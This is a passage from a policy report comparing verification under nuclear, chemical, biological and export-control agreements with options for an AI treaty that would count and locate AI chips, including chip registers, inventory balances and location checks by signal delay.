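No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb avoided the safeguards instead. Baker lists Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria as having built secret facilities that ordinary safeguards failed to reveal.

Iraq was the most damaging case. It came close to making a weapon, and did some of the work in buildings next to the declared sites that inspectors were visiting. The outside world learned how far the programme had gone only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

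The governments that negotiated the standard agreement around 1970 designed it to cover declared facilities, so the inspectors had not overlooked anything they were supposed to find. Historians suggest several reasons for this design: negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, doubted that most countries could build a complete fuel cycle alone, and thought wide-ranging inspections would be unacceptable. The assumption about intelligence agencies proved wrong in Iraq.

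The IAEA made some changes quickly because it already had the authority. It began taking environmental samples, such as by wiping surfaces to collect tiny particles, and asked for building designs earlier. Other changes needed a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. It requires a state to declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and research that uses no nuclear material, and it lets inspectors visit places the state has not declared.

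That right has limits. At a location outside the declared list, inspectors normally start with environmental samples and can take further steps if the results don't settle the question. A government may say it cannot provide access, but it must then try to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as access to a neighbouring site. Inspectors also need some idea of where to look, and Baker concludes that the IAEA still depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to identify suspect sites.

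Joining the protocol is voluntary. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a website about nuclear disarmament, the IAEA concluded for 2021 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 countries with the protocol. It was still assessing whether 60 others with the protocol had anything undeclared. In 45 countries with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it could conclude only that declared material was in peaceful use.

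Baker finds no known major failure where the protocol was in force, but few states have tested it. No government is known to have built or run a secret fuel plant while under the protocol. This may be because the protocol deters cheating, or because the states most likely to cheat stayed out.

An AI treaty limited to declared data centres would repeat the original mistake of nuclear inspections. Its drafters could include a right to visit undeclared sites from the start, even if the parties rarely used it at first. Adding that right later might require every party to ratify the change, including any that were hiding sites.

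### When the host ends the monitoring

North Korea shows how much inspectors can learn from a false declaration. It accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1992 and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign. Laboratory analysis of samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times, so it must have produced more than it admitted. The government refused access to two suspected waste sites, and the dispute became an international crisis.

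Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors. IAEA inspectors lived nearby and monitored the freeze with seals and cameras until 2002. The United States then accused North Korea of a separate, secret effort to enrich uranium, and the deal collapsed. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

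For eight years, monitoring confirmed that the known plutonium plants were idle, but it could not rule out activity elsewhere, and it ended when the host wanted it to. Even so, Baker judges that the freeze probably slowed the weapons programme.

A country that left an AI treaty could move faster than North Korea did. After expelling the inspectors, North Korea still had to extract more plutonium and build a device, but a government with a working data centre could begin a forbidden training run on the day it left the treaty. A long notice period, such as the twelve months in MIRI's draft, would help only if the other parties could keep the chips under control during that time.

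Iran's case is closer to the problem of counting chips because its 2015 deal with six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, applied safeguards to equipment as well as material. Inspectors continuously monitored the workshops that made centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and the stores that held spare ones. They also tracked uranium from the mines and mills. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to seek approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. Most of the special measures were due to expire after 10 to 25 years.

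Centrifuges, like AI chips, can be counted at the factory and later installed in a secret building. If inspectors know how many a factory has made and where each one is, a hidden plant must either use centrifuges missing from the records or have its own supplier.

After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment but kept applying the Additional Protocol for some years. Baker recounts that, in that period, IAEA samples from three suspected sites contained uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and the deal's additional monitoring. In June 2022 it removed many of the agency's cameras, and the IAEA could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had.

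A gap like that is difficult to repair. If inspectors later return to the factory, they can count new machines, but they must still estimate what it produced while they were away. A chip register would have the same weakness. If a large chip factory went unmonitored for six months, inspectors could remain unsure how many chips it had made until those chips were obsolete.

Force has not been a simple substitute for nuclear agreements. Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into giving up the programme had not yet succeeded.

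### How Washington and Moscow counted missiles

The early agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no inspectors. The SALT I agreements of 1972 relied on national technical means (each side's own satellites and other remote sensors) because the Soviets regarded inspections as a cover for spying. Large missile silos were visible from space, so satellites were enough for a rough count.

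The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range weapons. Under all three treaties, the parties first exchanged data on the number, type, location and dimensions of the missiles and other weapons covered, and updated it when something changed.

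Baker explains that a detailed declaration is useful even if the government making it might lie, because the details make a lie easier to expose. If Russia reported only a national total, the United States would have to find nearly every missile to disprove it. If Russia reported a number for each base, one visit to one base could expose a false entry. Serial numbers made it harder to move the same missile between bases ahead of the inspectors, or to replace a missing one with another.

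Under INF, each country also stationed monitors outside one of the other's missile plants, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets in Utah. A team of up to 30 guarded the perimeter without entering the plant. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where the team could measure, weigh or, when necessary, X-ray it. START I used the same technique, but New START dropped it. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said it was expensive and not very useful.

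The three treaties set annual limits on inspections of missile bases, ranging from 10 to 28, and New START allowed each side 18. The host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The host did not know in advance which base or missile the inspectors would choose, so any declaration might be checked even though visits were few.

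These treaties also allowed for military emergencies. START I let a party suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. A government that expected to need its data centres in a war might demand a similar clause in an AI treaty. The other parties would then be unable to monitor those centres when they were most worried about them.

Neither side is widely thought to have kept many more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed. The most serious accusation came twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States said Russia had secretly developed and tested a missile the treaty banned. The United States later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. The United States detected the missile but did not persuade Russia to give it up.

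Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House cites Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as the reasons it was not extended. No agreement has replaced it.

### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Chips are easier to inventory than plutonium because they are separate items, so the number unaccounted for should be zero. Suppose the imaginary site in the specimen declaration starts the year with its 40,000 chips, receives 2,100 and removes 2,000. It should have 40,100. If inspectors find 40,080, 20 chips are missing, and the operator cannot blame measurement error. Those 20 chips are equivalent to 50 H100s, about three times the threshold in MIRI's draft.

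An operator could hide missing chips by putting fakes in the racks. Inspectors would then have to test a random sample, for example by having each chip authenticate itself, and the sample size would depend on how small a theft they wanted to detect. To meet the IAEA's standard of a 90 percent chance of detection, they would need to test only 22 of the 40,000 chips to find at least one fake if 4,000 were fake. If 400 were fake, they would need to test about 230. If only seven were fake, enough to exceed MIRI's threshold, they would need to test about 11,200.

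A treaty would therefore need its own version of the significant quantity. Sixteen H100-equivalents may be a reasonable threshold for deciding which clusters must be declared, but detecting a loss that small at every stocktake would be very demanding. The IAEA uses a detection probability of 20 percent where it sees less need for assurance. A treaty could likewise accept a lower detection probability for small losses and spend more effort on large ones.

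The IAEA can space out inspections because a state needs weeks or months to turn most nuclear materials into a weapon. Timing inspections is harder for chips, because stolen ones are ready to use once they have power, cooling and a network. The 4,000 chips in the example could reach MIRI's training limit in about three days, so by the IAEA's logic inspectors would have to check the stock every few days.

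Even a perfect count of AI chips would miss a breach in which no chip moves. Uranium put in a bomb is no longer available to the power station it came from, and a test flight uses up a missile, so a count can reveal both. An AI chip can work on a forbidden training run overnight and return to its declared task by morning without leaving its rack. Switching tasks may take only minutes. Counting chips limits how much computing a country could misuse, but inspectors need separate evidence of how the country uses it.

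Particles of enriched uranium can remain in a building long after the work has stopped, which is how the IAEA found traces at the three Iranian sites. A training run leaves no isotopic trace on a chip, and the operator can delete the files. Ansari treats power monitoring as the AI counterpart of environmental sampling, but that sampling can reveal activity from years before the inspectors arrived. A power meter can do that only if it was already installed when the activity took place and kept a trustworthy record.

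The problem is worse at a distance. A worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, because explosions send waves through the ground and air. A data centre gives off heat, but permitted work could produce similar heat. Ansari adds that radiation detectors at a border can find nuclear material, whereas chips emit nothing that would reveal smuggling. Chips are also far smaller than the missiles that monitors looked for at Votkinsk, so guards at a chip factory would have to search bags as well as lorries.

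Hidden stocks should be a less lasting problem for an AI treaty than for nuclear agreements. Plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades, so an error in an old declaration stays dangerous. Hidden AI chips lose value as faster ones appear. If inspectors control new production, the share of the world's computing power that a government could have hidden before the treaty will shrink. But better algorithms let old chips do more.

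Baker acknowledges many of these differences. The argument for optimism applies to very large training runs on specialised chips, and depends on those chips having built-in features that let inspectors verify their use. For each of the main objections that governments might raise (secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent), Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that overcame a similar or greater difficulty.

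Nuclear agreements offer strong precedents for checking compliance despite secrecy. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear missiles were, which was surely at least as hard as disclosing the location of a data centre. States have also let inspectors work near secret centrifuges and warheads. A rough calculation suggests that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as the IAEA's nuclear safeguards, or less. That estimate dates from April 2023, before much of the recent growth in data centres, and excludes the cost of redesigning chips.

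The assumption about the chips is the weak point, because nuclear inspectors never had to work out what a computer had been calculating without seeing the secret information on it. Baker concedes that nuclear arms control has no obvious equivalent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether such checks could work between states. The most optimistic experts it cites expected production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

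Nuclear agreements may have overcome each of these difficulties separately, but that does not show that an AI treaty could overcome all of them together. There would also be less fear to drive the negotiations. Baker notes that governments negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative in 2023. Governments may accept less intrusion and expense for a danger they have not seen.

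Which countries are inspected matters as much as the technology. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, including the United States and China, do not have to accept comprehensive safeguards. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA applied safeguards to selected facilities in those five countries under voluntary agreements, which allow them to withdraw material from safeguards. An AI treaty would need its most thorough inspections in the United States and China, where the IAEA has never had the full access it has in Japan or Brazil. New START is the better model for inspections between those two countries because it had two armed rivals, the United States and Russia, inspect each other, although China was never a party to it.

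Baker advises developing secure ways to check chips and setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers that the parties can extend. Nuclear inspections grew in this way, from research reactors to all declared facilities and, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, to undeclared ones. Ansari also favours building in layers, but says that nuclear governance began with US–Soviet agreements and then expanded into the NPT. However, the first treaty limits on the two countries' missiles came in 1972, four years after the NPT opened for signature. This history gives little reason to delay a wider AI agreement until Washington and Beijing reach a bargain. Other countries could start by accounting for their own chips, although their inspectors would see only a small part of the world's supply until the two largest powers joined.

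## How have agreements on chemicals, biology and dual-use exports handled verification?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for international inspection of private companies, because most of the sites it covers make ordinary commercial products. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a similar class of weapon but has no inspectors. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, also has no inspectors. It only coordinates lists of goods that need an export licence.

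### How the chemical treaty reaches industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, and making or keeping one for that purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling bombs. Inspectors could never check everyone who handles a toxic chemical, so the treaty directs most of their work with three lists, or "schedules". Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. A further category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of them could switch to weapon ingredients. The annexes to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*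 set these annual quantities for each site:

| Category | Examples | Declaration above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard agent | Small laboratory amounts | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard agent | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
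| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing gas masks.

A small user of a Schedule 2 chemical must report it but is not routinely inspected. An AI treaty could also set separate thresholds for reporting and inspection. For instance, it could require declarations above 1,000 H100-equivalents and regular inspections above 10,000, instead of using MIRI's single threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

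AI chips would fit best in the chemical treaty's Schedule 3, because companies make them in huge numbers for legitimate customers. Inspections under Schedule 3 are light, whereas most AI proposals would apply their closest monitoring to this kind of product. The treaty is therefore a precedent for letting foreign inspectors into private plants, but not for the intensity of inspection in these proposals.

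Each party needs a domestic law that requires companies to report and to admit inspectors. In Britain this is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the office responsible for declarations, inspections and licences is part of that department. Companies send their figures to the office, which submits a national declaration to the OPCW.

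The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours' notice at a Schedule 3 site. Officials from the host country escort the inspectors. India's National Authority for the CWC encourages its escorts to study the OPCW's handbook on declarations beforehand. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative events at which inspectors check that the site's declaration is correct.

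The same organisation counted more than 5,500 OPCW inspections at weapons and commercial sites between April 1997 and June 2014. Inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, so after seventeen years roughly three in five had never been inspected. In the years before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. At that rate, it would need about twenty years to visit 5,000 sites once each. An AI treaty could cover very large data centres much better because there are so few of them, but a threshold of 16 chips would bring in many small ones.

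### Challenge inspections and managed access

Any party can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-government Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and cannot refuse the inspection. The host can dispute the boundary of the area, but it must let the team inside within 108 hours of arrival. Until then, the host records every vehicle that leaves, and inspectors can watch the exits.

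The host could have five days between the warning and the inspection. That may be tolerable for chemistry, since nerve agents leave breakdown products that are hard to remove completely. But in five days, the imaginary data centre in the specimen declaration could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent of its peak speed, which is seventeen times MIRI's limit, and the host could then delete the files. Watching the exits would do more to detect the removal of chips, because moving thousands of them takes lorries.

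Once inside, inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. Samples can also be sent to designated laboratories abroad. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the OPCW, these laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests.

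The permitted measures also include logging off computers and turning off data displays. This hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the tanks and pipes. At a data centre, the computers hold both the company's secrets and the evidence, so an AI treaty that copied the clause would let the host conceal the activity under investigation. Inspectors would need something like the restricted chemical test, which reveals only the answer to one agreed question.

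No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The OPCW has practised such inspections, and its list of news items includes a trial in the United States in August 2001. In the treaty's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, which Iran denied, but did not request an inspection. In April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

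Governments have good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. A request is a serious accusation and may reveal intelligence sources, and an inspection that finds nothing could appear to clear a guilty state. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much, and using the right becomes more provocative the longer it goes unused. New START avoided this problem for declared bases by giving each side an annual quota of inspections, which it could use without accusing anyone. An AI treaty could likewise give parties a yearly quota of short-notice visits, including visits to undeclared sites.

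### How states closed their weapons factories

Countries that had made chemical weapons had to stop production immediately and close their factories within 90 days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article V, reproduced by the legal website Lewik, allows only the activity needed to close these sites and requires inspections and monitoring with instruments installed on site.

The owner began by describing the factory. Under the declaration rules published by OPCW, this description includes a site diagram, a process flow diagram, and an inventory of buildings, specialised equipment and spare parts. It also covers when production ended and whether anyone has since modified the factory for other work. The copy of the rules published by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) also lists the normal pattern of safety and security activity at the closed site. Inspectors who know when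 guards and maintenance staff usually come and go are more likely to notice an attempt to restart production.

Closure involved physical changes that inspectors could see. The treaty's methods include disconnecting production equipment from its controls and utilities, blocking pipes with solid plates, disabling safety systems used only for weapons production, and cutting off road and rail access for heavy loads. Inspectors could then fit seals and sensors and return to check them. The owner could still guard the building and keep it safe.

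Because a closed chemical weapons factory could reopen, the Chemical Weapons Convention required states to start destroying their factories within a year of joining, and gave the original members ten years to finish. States could convert a factory to peaceful production only with the approval of the other parties, and the converted factory could be no easier to turn back to weapons production than any comparable factory. Inspectors kept a right of access for ten years after conversion. States temporarily used some factories to destroy chemical weapons. Before Syria reported another site in 2026, fourteen countries had declared 97 factories, of which they had destroyed 74 and converted 23.

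This shows that governments will let foreigners watch them shut down military facilities. A data centre could be shut down in a similar sequence, starting with its power supply. But the chemical treaty treats conversion to permitted use as an exception, whereas a data centre's owner would nearly always want to convert the same chips. Monitoring might therefore have to continue for as long as the chips remained useful.

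### Declared stockpiles and Syria's hidden weapons

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons, which had once totalled about 72,000 tonnes. It finished eleven years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's extended deadline, but few disarmament agreements have removed so much under international supervision.

The total covers only what governments declared. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* accuses Russia of repeatedly violating the convention, although Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. Syria gave the inspectors a false account from the start.

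Syria joined the convention in 2013, under foreign pressure after a chemical attack near Damascus. According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW coordinated their destruction. Inspectors found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and ten years later the OPCW still could not accept it as accurate and complete. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before, because it had repeatedly used poison gas.

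The largest gaps began to close only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program. In August 2025, former weapons experts from the Assad government gave information about one site holding undeclared items. Poor security delayed a visit to the site until 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

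In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria's new government amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites and munitions. OPCW members restored the country's voting rights in July, and in August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Land mines, damaged sites and missing records still slow the search.

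The OPCW's inspectors recognised that Syria's declaration was wrong, but they could not make the Assad government correct it. To find the weapons, they needed documents, witnesses and a cooperative host. An AI treaty could face the same stalemate over an inconsistent chip register. The owner could train models on the hidden chips long before anyone resolved it.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

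The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, while Western governments doubted both the military value of the weapons and the chances of verifying a ban. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

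The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many for Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Defectors described the scale of the programme to Western governments from 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

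After these revelations, the parties reconsidered verification. Between 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts known as VEREX assessed 21 possible measures, ranging from monitoring scientific publications to sampling inside laboratories. They concluded that no single measure would be sufficient but that some combinations could increase confidence. Verification was technically difficult because a few cells can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, so there is no stock to count as there is with plutonium. The equipment for growing them is also common in vaccine factories.

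In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decided to negotiate a binding protocol. A paper from that year's BWC Special Conference records that many delegations hoped to finish drafting it by 1996. The parties were still negotiating in 2001, when the chairman produced a compromise text. It would have required declarations from the most relevant laboratories and factories, allowed short visits to a random selection of them, and provided for investigations of suspected breaches.

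The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that visits to declared sites would not catch a determined cheat, who would work elsewhere, and that inspectors might learn commercial secrets or details of American defences against biological attack. They also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls. European governments and other supporters replied that the draft was an imperfect but useful compromise, because declarations and investigations would make cheating harder and more expensive even if they could not guarantee detection. Some critics added that the United States had helped to weaken the measures it then called inadequate.

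The American argument about detection was strong, because a small hidden laboratory would have been enough for a weapons programme. The argument about secrets was weaker, because American companies already accepted chemical inspections under managed access, although a biotechnology firm's most valuable secret may be the organism an inspector wants to sample. Supporters had the better argument on deterrence if an unreliable inspection system can still be useful. The same disagreement is likely over AI. Training a frontier model currently takes so many chips that, like making plutonium, it is harder to hide than growing bacteria. If better algorithms let a small hidden cluster do the same work, AI inspections would face the same detection problem as biological ones.

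Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a conference of the parties set up a new working group that decides by consensus. The United States had proposed a group of its own in 2021, the specialist reporting service CBW Events noted at the time. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures.

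By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, including most of the passages on verification. They have one week left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warns in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that failure could undo years of work.

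The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends creating another working group to develop verification measures and report to a conference due in 2032, so adopting the draft would not start inspections yet. The chairman has suggested that the 2027 conference could put some of the report's decisions into effect immediately. The draft would also increase the treaty's permanent staff from four to seven, compared with about 500 at the OPCW.

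### Export lists without inspections

Exports are among the hardest subjects in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) talks. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some governments want easier access to materials and technology for peaceful use, while others want to keep their right to refuse sales that could contribute to weapons. A treaty that kept AI chips from countries outside it, or from some of its own parties, would invite the same dispute.

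The Wassenaar Arrangement deals only with exports. It began work in 1996 as the successor to a Western committee that had restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. India became its 42nd member in 2017. Russia is also a member, but China is not. Members agree on lists of conventional arms and of dual-use goods, including advanced electronics and computers, with technical thresholds. Each government puts the controls into its own law and decides which exports to license. Members exchange information about some of the sales they approve or refuse.

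The arrangement is not a treaty, and it has no inspectors to confirm that an exporter applies the list or that a buyer uses the goods as promised. But it means governments don't each have to invent their own definition of a fast chip, and companies face similar rules in many countries. An AI treaty could use the same method for its list of chips and chip-making machines.

Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists need consensus, which became much harder to reach after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States, Japan and several European countries have since adopted some controls on advanced technology outside the arrangement. The American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, introduced in October 2022, did not come from the lists either. They aim to slow China's progress, so they give China little reason to accept an export list as a neutral safety standard.

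### The agreements compared

The table sets these agreements beside the nuclear, aviation and shipping ones, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

| Agreement | What is counted or checked | Who inspects | How secrets are protected | How a suspected site is reached | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards under the NPT | Uranium and plutonium at declared sites | IAEA | Escorts, limits on routine access | Little practical access before the Additional Protocol | Iraq and others built secret facilities |
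| Additional Protocol | Also mines, centrifuge factories and research | IAEA | Managed access | Samples and visits, often after an intelligence tip | Joining is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea | Whether the known plutonium plants were idle | IAEA | Monitoring limited to the frozen plants | No general right of access | North Korea expelled the inspectors |
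| 2015 Iran deal | Uranium, centrifuges and their production | IAEA | Managed access | Additional Protocol | The United States left, and Iran later ended the extra monitoring |
| SALT I | Missile launchers | Each side, by satellite | No inspectors on site | Satellites only | Satellites could give only a rough count |
| INF, START I and New START | Missiles, launchers and, in the START treaties, bombers | The United States and Russia (earlier the Soviet Union) | Covers over warheads | Satellites, with visits mainly to declared sites | Russia built a banned missile, and New START expired |
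| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, factories and listed chemicals | OPCW | Managed access, restricted sample tests | Challenge inspection, apparently never requested | Syria hid weapons and sites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | Nobody | No inspections | Complaint to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Exports of listed goods | National authorities only | Each government handles its own licences | No right of access | Consensus slowed updates, and members acted separately |
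| Chicago Convention | Aviation standards | National regulators, with ICAO audits | Restricted security information | Foreign states can refuse access to their airspace | Many states did not report their differences |
| SOLAS | Ship safety and certificates | National authorities and foreign ports, with IMO audits | Few state secrets involved | Inspection when a ship enters port | Early amendments stalled, and one round of audits took ten years |
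| Council of Europe AI convention | No hardware | No inspectors | Exclusions for defence and national security | No right of access | Too few ratifications to take effect |

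## How could the parties count AI chips and find undeclared data centres?

Inspectors could count new AI chips fairly reliably, because nearly all of them come from a few factories and each can carry a serial number. Chips sold before the treaty would be harder to count. In 2026 outside researchers could name the owners of more than three-quarters of the world's AI chips, but they had located only 15 percent.

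### From the factory to the scrapyard

Inspectors would have to start counting before chips can be identified individually. A factory prints many copies of a processor on a silicon disc called a wafer, cuts the wafer up, tests the pieces and packages the good ones with memory. A standard wafer holds roughly 60 processors the size of the one in an H100. Some always fail, and an outsider cannot easily tell how many failures are normal, so a factory could divert good chips by reporting them as rejects. Inspectors would therefore need to count the wafers going in and the finished chips and rejects coming out, and watch the factory destroy the rejects. They could check their counts against memory supplies, because each model of chip needs a fixed number of memory stacks and very few firms make the stacks.

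Once a chip passes its tests, the manufacturer can fix its secret key and enter its serial number in the register. Under Article V of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, each party must submit a register of its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. The register must list the chips' location, type, quantity, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. A party must also give 14 days' notice before it moves any chips, and the treaty's technical body must approve the move, which inspectors may watch. For international transfers, both the sender and the receiver report to the technical body, so if chips go missing on the way, the two reports should differ.

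The notice period would complicate ordinary repairs. If five or six chips failed each day at the specimen site, the operator would probably store them and send them in monthly batches of about 170.

Under the same draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may resell its parts without permission. Otherwise, someone could keep a working chip by falsely reporting it as broken.

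Koopmanschap and Barten think production tracking would be technically sufficient today if the parties also refused transfers to places outside the system and halted any factory that inspectors could not track. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for now because of its size and complexity. Their judgement does not cover law, commerce, sovereignty, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

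### Balancing a country's books

The nuclear inspectors' formula works for a whole country's chips as well as for one site. For example, a country's chips might all be the same model, each as fast as 2.5 H100s.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| On the register on 1 January | 300,000 |
| Made at home | + 20,000 |
| Imported | + 82,000 |
| Exported | − 15,000 |
| Destroyed, with certificates | − 24,000 |
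| Expected on 31 December | 363,000 |
| Found in declared data centres | 357,400 |
| Found in stores, repair shops and shipments | 4,800 |
| Missing | 800 |

The missing chips are 0.2 percent of the total, but they are equivalent to 2,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

Inspectors could use serial numbers to decide where to start looking. For example, they might find that 500 of the missing chips cleared customs but never reached a data centre, and that the other 300 were last recorded at a repair shop. A real country would need a separate balance for each chip model, since otherwise an operator could replace a new chip with an old one without changing the total.

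These books would also balance if the country had left 30,000 chips off the register at the start. To find those chips, inspectors would have to compare the first declaration with past sales. For example, if manufacturers' records show that the country received 390,000 chips before the treaty, and it can prove that it exported 25,000 and scrapped 35,000, it should have declared 330,000.

Past sales records are less reliable than a register would be, because chips have changed hands through resellers and smugglers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia disputes the scale of the problem. According to *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), the company told Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases was less than half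 of one percent. That figure excludes smuggling that investigators did not detect.

### Checking location by signal delay

Inspectors cannot visit every chip each week, so they would want to check locations remotely. Internet addresses are weak evidence of a chip's location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at addresses registered in China, but The Vanguard USA reports that Lava warned the traffic could have passed through China from hardware elsewhere.

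A better method uses the speed of light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds sets a limit:

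maximum distance = 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The calculation divides by two because the signal goes out and back. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 km away, but it could be in Singapore or Bangkok. The real distance is usually well below the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Measurements from several servers would narrow the area further.

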